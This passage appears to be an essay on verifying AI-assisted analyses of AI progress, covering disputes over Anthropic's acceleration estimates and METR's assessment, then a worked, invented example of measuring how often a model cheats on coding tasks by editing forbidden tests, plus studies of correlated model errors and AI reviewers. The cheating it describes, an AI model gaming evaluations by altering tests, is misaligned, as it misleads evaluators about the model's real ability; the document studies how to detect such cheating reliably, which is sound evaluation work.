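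*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did not verify the conversion, but it notes that the plotted score for Claude 3 Opus, an early 2024 model, differs from Epoch's published figure, while most of the other points match. It treats this mismatch as a sign that Claude Opus might have made errors. The mismatch could be an error, but if the chart shows converted scores, some mismatch is expected, because Anthropic's benchmarks may rate a model differently from Epoch's. Telling these explanations apart would require redoing the conversion and checking whether the same point is out of place.

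A mistake about where the numbers came from is better documented. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd cited an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview on the public scale, which would be on trend. He then asked whether readers should trust that version or Anthropic's, as if they were separate measurements. A commenter pointed out that both used Anthropic's data. Todd adds in a footnote that 161 was probably slightly too high because the conversion had not fully corrected for the wrong Sonnet.

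The conversion also apparently barely changed Mythos Preview's score, which is about the same as the one read off Anthropic's chart. Naam's less dramatic conclusion seems to come mainly from comparing Mythos Preview with the whole industry. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was meaningful but preferred to compare Claude models with one another, because Mythos Preview presumably shares whatever weaknesses held back earlier Claude models. Both results can be right, because Mowshowitz's comparison measures Anthropic's rate of progress, while Naam's measures the progress of the best model from any company.

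### METR's assessment in November

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as the statistical uncertainty.

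This is much closer to Anthropic's 1.86 than to its 4.28. It is better supported because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the results for the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed, but that the results for the internal models rule this out.

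They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in speed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with a different set of models and different trend lines. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster trend began ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, it was 1.69 times. Both figures fall within METR's interval. dprkay still thought METR was probably right about the current rate, but that the speed-up for much of 2026 had been nearer 1.5 times. An AI tool can easily produce another plausible chart from the same few points, and the choice between the charts depends on assumptions that can't be tested with those points.

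When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, proposes instead that Anthropic's acceleration is a one-off change that OpenAI went through earlier. On this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The late-2025 acceleration also appears in the public ECI, so it isn't just a product of Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

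The cause of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress sped up by AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but an index of benchmark scores can't separate AI's contribution from that of new training methods or more staff. METR relied partly on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore debate the slope, but they can't assess most of the case for what caused it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

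This assessment also used AI tools. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, so Claude models presumably helped measure how fast Claude models were improving.

### Two forum disputes over GPT-5.2's answers

Two smaller cases concern METR's time horizons. In one, a forum post argued that the slopes of AI models' success curves were approaching the slope for people. If that continued, the post's formula would give an infinite time horizon relative to people. A commenter replied that neither they nor GPT-5.2 found the trend consistent enough.

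The commenter had used the ratio of each model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, a ratio that depends on the slope. Among 12 OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 had the lowest ratio, at 3.49, and the other 11 ranged from 4.30 to 6.76 with no clear trend. GPT-5.2's verdict was a fair description of those numbers.

The post's author couldn't open the link to the GPT-5.2 session, so they reran the regression in Python with METR's official slopes and release dates. This gave a significant trend, with a p-value of about 0.04. The author said the commenter's figures contained errors, possibly from rounding, and that the two lists of models differed. For example, the commenter had included o4-mini, a smaller model.

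The author's result was not strong either. The p-value was apparently one-sided, counting only a trend in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Across all companies, the trend became significant only after the author added Claude Opus 4.5, so that conclusion depended on a single new model too. The author had described the trend as noisy and preferred a different way of extrapolating.

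In the other case, a commenter thought METR's 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 was too high and used GPT-5.2 to estimate a more realistic one, getting 190 to 210 minutes. The method was to project forward from Opus 4, assuming that Opus models improved at the same rate as Sonnet models had from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. On four other measures, Opus 4.5 ranged from about a month behind this projection to 2.4 months ahead of it, but its 50% horizon was 4.5 months ahead.

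The commenter couldn't share the session because it was in a private workspace, but described the method and posted enough results for a partial check. Being 1.3 months ahead corresponded to a horizon of about 200 minutes, and being 2.4 months ahead to about 226. These figures imply that horizons double about every six months, and at that rate being 4.5 months ahead corresponds to roughly METR's figure of 289 minutes. The arithmetic is therefore consistent, but the six-month doubling time is a weak point because it came from only two Sonnet models. With Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the projection would have been higher and the gap smaller.

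Another commenter had asked other models a similar question. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated two to four hours, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated six to seven. METR's own estimate was still about 4.9 hours in March 2026, after it had expanded its task suite and corrected its fitting error. That supports the original figure, although many of the same tasks were used for both METR estimates.

In both disputes, the assumptions and data that people gave the model, or accepted from it, mattered more than any calculation error. Readers found the problems because the commenters had posted their numbers. Readers could not inspect either GPT-5.2 session, but ErnestScribbler published the AI-written code for the later re-analysis of time horizons.

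We can't estimate from these cases how often AI-assisted analyses go wrong. We know about them because someone objected, and people are more likely to object to a surprising result than to one they expected. If a user privately accepts a wrong answer from GPT-5.2, nobody else can find the error. We also don't know how many analyses were right. Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of analyses, including those that nobody had disputed.

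### A derivation that only Claude had checked

Kwa's July 2026 note for METR, whose mathematics Claude had checked but no second person had, estimates how much AI had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI didn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model,

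increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Kwa then varied how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, coding must have become at least 23 times faster to explain the extra code, and researchers now spend most of their time on other things. If it substitutes well, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers spend more of their time coding. The two effects nearly cancel over a wide range of assumptions, so the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

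This part of the note is easy to verify, because Kwa published the formulas. Recalculating the main table from them gives the same results, so Claude's check seems to have been sound.

The disagreement is about whether eight times as much code is eight times as much useful code. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 with a middle value of 1.83 and an allowance for AI helping less with important code. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thought it plausible that the real increase in code was nearer 2.5 times. Under the simple formula, research would then increase by a factor of only 1.6.

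Kwa still considered an increase of more than twofold likely, and said at the start of the note that others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's internal data on what the new code does might at least partly resolve the disagreement, but checking the algebra again would not.

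## How to check an AI-made analysis against independent work

Researchers can check an AI-made analysis for mistakes before anyone objects to it. An invented example will show what each check can and can't do.

An evaluator ran two versions of a model on the same 100 programming tasks, ten times per task, and an LLM classifier labelled each run as cheating or not. The evaluator gave the files to an AI analyst and asked whether cheating had increased. The analyst reported that the cheating rate had doubled, from 3.0% for the older version to 5.8% for the newer one (p = 0.002).

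### Fix the question before seeing the results

In these data, how much cheating increased depends on whether you count runs or tasks. The newer version cheated in more runs than the older one, but it cheated at least once on 19 tasks, compared with 18 for the older version. An AI analyst that is free to choose the measure can report whichever result is more striking.

The evaluator should therefore write down the estimand and the main specification before anyone runs an analysis. The estimand here could be the change in the percentage of runs with cheating on programming tasks of this kind. "Of this kind" means the 100 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set, so the margin of error has to account for which tasks were sampled. The specification covers which runs to exclude, which test to use and how to calculate the margin of error. When Gao and Xiao had agents re-analyse published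 studies, one agent had to name the significance test in writing before another calculated any estimates.

A fixed plan prevents the analyst from searching for a favourable result. In Miao and colleagues' immigration study, agents with opposing beliefs diverged most during that search. A fixed plan can still be a bad one, and readers can't tell from the plan alone whether its author had already looked at the data.

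### Confirm that the inputs match the published data

The evaluator's records list 1,000 runs for each version, but the AI analyst's table has 1,040 rows for the newer one. The evaluation had restarted partway through, and the log listed the runs of four tasks twice. Ten of the 40 extra rows were labelled as cheating. Without the 40 extra rows, the newer version cheated in 50 of 1,000 runs, or 5.0%, so the rate rose by two thirds instead of doubling.

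A similar mix-up occurred in a real search for cheating. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind a family of coding benchmarks, was checking how often each AI system's code exactly matched the reference solution. A system called Honeycomb stood out. The investigator then noticed that its file held 2,236 predictions, although the benchmark had 500 tasks. On the correct 500, 16 predictions matched (3.2%), which was normal. The other 1,736 matched unusually often but had never counted towards the score.

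A row count can be right even when the analyst has misunderstood a column. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of AI agents on neuroscience datasets, found that failures were rarely simple crashes. Some agents assumed what the data meant without checking the documentation or the raw values. The paper recommends that data owners publish working analysis code, and suggests that publishing expected statistics could also help. For an evaluator, these could be the number of runs, the pass rate and the number of flagged runs for each task.

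This check can't catch errors already in the published data, including wrong labels. For those, people need to read a random sample of transcripts from each version and apply the statistical corrections for classifier error.

### Run the code on simulated data

The evaluator next runs the AI analyst's code on simulated data with a known answer. One set of simulations should contain a doubling, to test whether the code detects it. Another should contain no change, to measure how often the code wrongly reports one.

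The simulated data should have the same complications as the real data, such as correlated runs. Suppose each version tends to cheat on particular tasks, so that any two runs of the same version on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. With ten runs per task, the variance of each cheating rate is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the runs were independent. The AI analyst's code ignores this correlation, so although its estimates are right on average, it reports a significant difference about 31% of the time when nothing has changed, instead of 5%. When the standard error accounts for the correlation, the 2-point rise has a 95% interval from −1.3 to +5.3 points, so it could be chance.

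This kind of mistake produces no error message, so a simulation is a good way to find it. But a simulation exposes only the errors its author allowed for. If the code wrongly treats runs as independent, it will still pass when the simulated runs are independent. An AI analyst that writes both the analysis and the simulation may well overlook the same thing in both, so a person should decide what the simulated data look like.

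### Have someone write a second analysis

A second analyst should get the original logs and the written question, but not the first analyst's code, cleaned table or result. They should also use a different method if there is a suitable one. Here they could calculate the change in the cheating rate for each task, then redraw the 100 tasks at random many times to see how much the average change varies. They would find a rise of about 2 points with a similarly wide interval. If nobody had counted the rows, they would have found the duplicates by checking why their rate was 5.0% and the AI analyst's was 5.8%. They would have got 5.8% too if they had started from the cleaned table.

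A check is independent of a mistake if it is no more likely to contain that mistake when the first analysis does. The same check can be independent of some mistakes but not others. A second run of the same model will often avoid a random slip, and in *Neurodata Without Boredom* most errors varied between runs. But if the model misreads an ambiguous column name every time, running it again won't reveal the mistake. A different model given the same prompt and files may misread the name too.

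### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

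Models can make the same mistakes, which limits what a majority vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula for correlated judges, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five small open-weight ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However,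 the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the vote of the three strong models (93.3%), because the small models were wrong so often.

Some shared errors come from hard questions or faulty answer keys rather than a shared misconception. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) examined four agents that had each judged whether 2,737 warnings from a code scanner were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them, when about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. But 265 of the 574 came from a single repository, where the code looked exploitable and the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Excluding that repository, all four were wrong about 309 warnings, still nearly five times the expected 65.

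*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes four models that made the same mistake because they followed the same convention. They calculated the energy involved in forming a chemical compound and reported it per mole, as chemists usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram. AI analysts could easily make a similar mistake with data, such as all assuming that a column of task times is in minutes when it is in seconds.

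Agreement between two AI analysts is better evidence when they started from different material and used different methods. A person who works from the logs is usually an even better second analyst, although people who learned statistics from the same textbooks also share errors.

### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer looks for faults in an existing analysis, which costs less than doing a new one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports a test of AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but pooling the comments from every system raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

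Pooling the models' objections helped much more than voting among models does. A vote discards any objection that only one model raises, but a pooled list keeps it for a person to check. Using different models is therefore more useful for finding possible faults than for confirming that there are none. The drawback is that the list is long. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the study didn't measure how many were wrong.

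In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10%. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors and 55% of the mathematical ones by reading alone. When it had the same instructions but could also run code, it found 91% and 71%. There were only about 45 errors of each type, so the exact gains are uncertain, but it makes sense that recalculating a number catches more errors than reading it.

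These errors were in the text of the papers. If the analysis itself is wrong, the paper may still describe the wrong result consistently. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that automated reviewers with the execution logs detected nearly all planted failures to run, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams that left most of the work to an AI were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors. They had particular trouble with code that ran but was based on a wrong idea of how to handle the data.

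A reviewer with access to the code and data can still catch errors. In Gao and Xiao's project, one agent had used an invalid shuffling procedure and called it a randomisation test. Another had let the real effect leak into a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. A separate reviewing agent caught them before the human reviewers looked at the work.

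In the cheating case, an AI reviewer with access to the code would have a good chance of noticing that the code treats the runs as independent, but a reviewer with only the finished report couldn't find the duplicated rows.

### Vary the choices and try new tasks

The evaluator can now see how far the result depends on choices that could reasonably have gone another way. If the analysis is Bayesian, one of these is the prior. A loose prior that allows up to a sevenfold change in either direction gives an estimated increase in the cheating rate of 54%. A tight one that makes changes of more than about 60% unlikely gives 13%. The data are evidently too weak to settle the matter alone. (Both figures use the corrected margin of error.)

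Leaving out a few tasks at a time reveals more. Two tasks account for 18 of the newer version's 50 flagged runs but only one of the older version's 30. Without those tasks, the rates are 3.0% and 3.3%. Counting all the specifications, as in a multiverse analysis, would show that the result is fragile, while listing the flagged runs by task shows which tasks to examine.

The evaluator could also run both versions on 100 new tasks. Suppose they cheat in 3.1% and 3.6% of runs. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −2.5 to +3.5 if the runs are as correlated as before. The original increase has not recurred, but the interval still includes a doubling of the cheating rate.

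If new runs cost too much, the evaluator can fit the statistical model to some of the existing tasks and test its predictions on the others. In METR's analysis of time horizons, Barry held out whole families of tasks, because having similar tasks on both sides of the split would make the predictions look better than they were. Testing on held-out data can show that a model has fitted the quirks of particular tasks, but not that a classifier makes the same mistake throughout the data.

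### Ask the people who collected the data

The code is now correct. People read the 18 flagged transcripts and confirm that the model edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, so the labels are correct too. The evaluator still doesn't know why two tasks changed so much.

An engineer who ran the evaluation then explains that a colleague added the ban on editing tests to those two tasks after the older version's runs. The older version had edited the tests in 17 of its 20 runs on those tasks, but its instructions allowed this, so the classifier rightly flagged only one of those runs, for other reasons. The model's behaviour had hardly changed between versions. Someone could have found the rule change by comparing the two sets of instructions, but not from any of the calculations.

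Hamin and Edelman caution that CAISI's cheating figures come from runs made for other purposes, and that the models and number of attempts varied between benchmarks. An outsider who compared the benchmarks without knowing this could mistake a difference in the sample for a difference in behaviour.

The people who collected the data may forget a change or have a stake in the answer, so it helps to ask for the change log as well. The conversation with them comes late in the sequence because the evaluator uses the earlier checks to work out what to ask. It would also be worth spending ten minutes at the start on a general question about the data.

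### Transluce's analysis plans

These checks are easier if the AI analyst leaves a clear record of what it did. A coding agent's log can contain hundreds of lines, which makes an important choice easy to miss. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) presents a way to break the work into steps that a person can inspect.

The coding agent writes a short Python program with two kinds of steps. A query step selects, groups or combines records from a database, and always gives the same result on the same data. A reading step sends each row of a query's result to a language model with a fixed prompt, and stores the answer with citations to the passages the model relied on. A later query step can count those answers, or another reading step can sort them into categories.

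Before calling the language model, the program uploads the whole plan to a web page, where a person can see each query, each prompt and the material the model will receive, and can approve the reading steps. In Transluce's demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a software benchmark. A query selected 200 successful runs, and GPT-5.5 scored each one for suspicious behaviour in a reading step. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

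With such a plan, anyone checking the invented case could open the query behind the 5.8%, see that it returned 1,040 rows, and read the classifier's exact prompt. They could also see small choices, such as how runs were selected. Transluce's demonstration took the first 200 runs in order of their identifiers. That is close to a random sample if the identifiers are random, but it would include only the earliest runs if the identifiers followed the order of the runs.

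The plan doesn't establish that the model's readings are correct. A person can use a citation to check why the model flagged a run, but cheating that the model missed will have no citation. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* documentation explains how to upload human labels and use them to measure a judge's performance, but the evaluator has to do the labelling.

Rerunning the plan also doesn't test whether the model's readings are stable, because the software reuses the stored result of any step that hasn't changed. Someone would have to ask the model again. Users can set the reading steps to run automatically, so a human may not have approved them. If the agent runs a regression on the results in ordinary Python, the displayed steps don't include it, and a reviewer would need to read the code. The final plan doesn't show how many other plans the user tried first.

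A language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a real one, so Transluce also recommends having the model measure each transcript separately and then looking at the resulting chart yourself. For the cheating case, that means labelling every run without telling the classifier which version produced it.

### What to disclose, and how much checking a claim deserves

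Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish the prompts behind an AI-made analysis as routinely as its code and data. A reader who wants to judge the cheating claim would need:

- the name and version of every model that labelled, analysed or reviewed the data
- the full prompts, including any hint about the expected result
- the rubric, with any changes made after the labelling began
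- the number of specifications and repeat analyses tried, including the discarded ones, and which specification came first
- what people checked, how they chose it, whether they had already seen the machine's answer, and what they found
- the code and data, or the reason for withholding them

An evaluator who didn't keep count of the specifications can say so, which is more useful than leaving the number out.

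The list takes little time to write if the evaluator keeps records from the start, but some of the checks take a lot of time or money. Reading the 80 flagged transcripts in the cheating case would take about 53 hours if each is 10,000 words long. New runs on 100 tasks could cost more than the original analysis. Checks this extensive are reasonable when a company will use the result to decide whether to delay or release a model, but not when the result is a passing remark in an appendix.

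For a minor claim, I would settle for the quick checks: a written question, a row count, a table of results by task and a short conversation with whoever ran the evaluation.

These checks would take under an hour here, and they would have stopped the evaluator from reporting that cheating had doubled. The evaluator should still state that nobody checked the labels by hand, because other people may later quote a minor claim as if it were a major finding.
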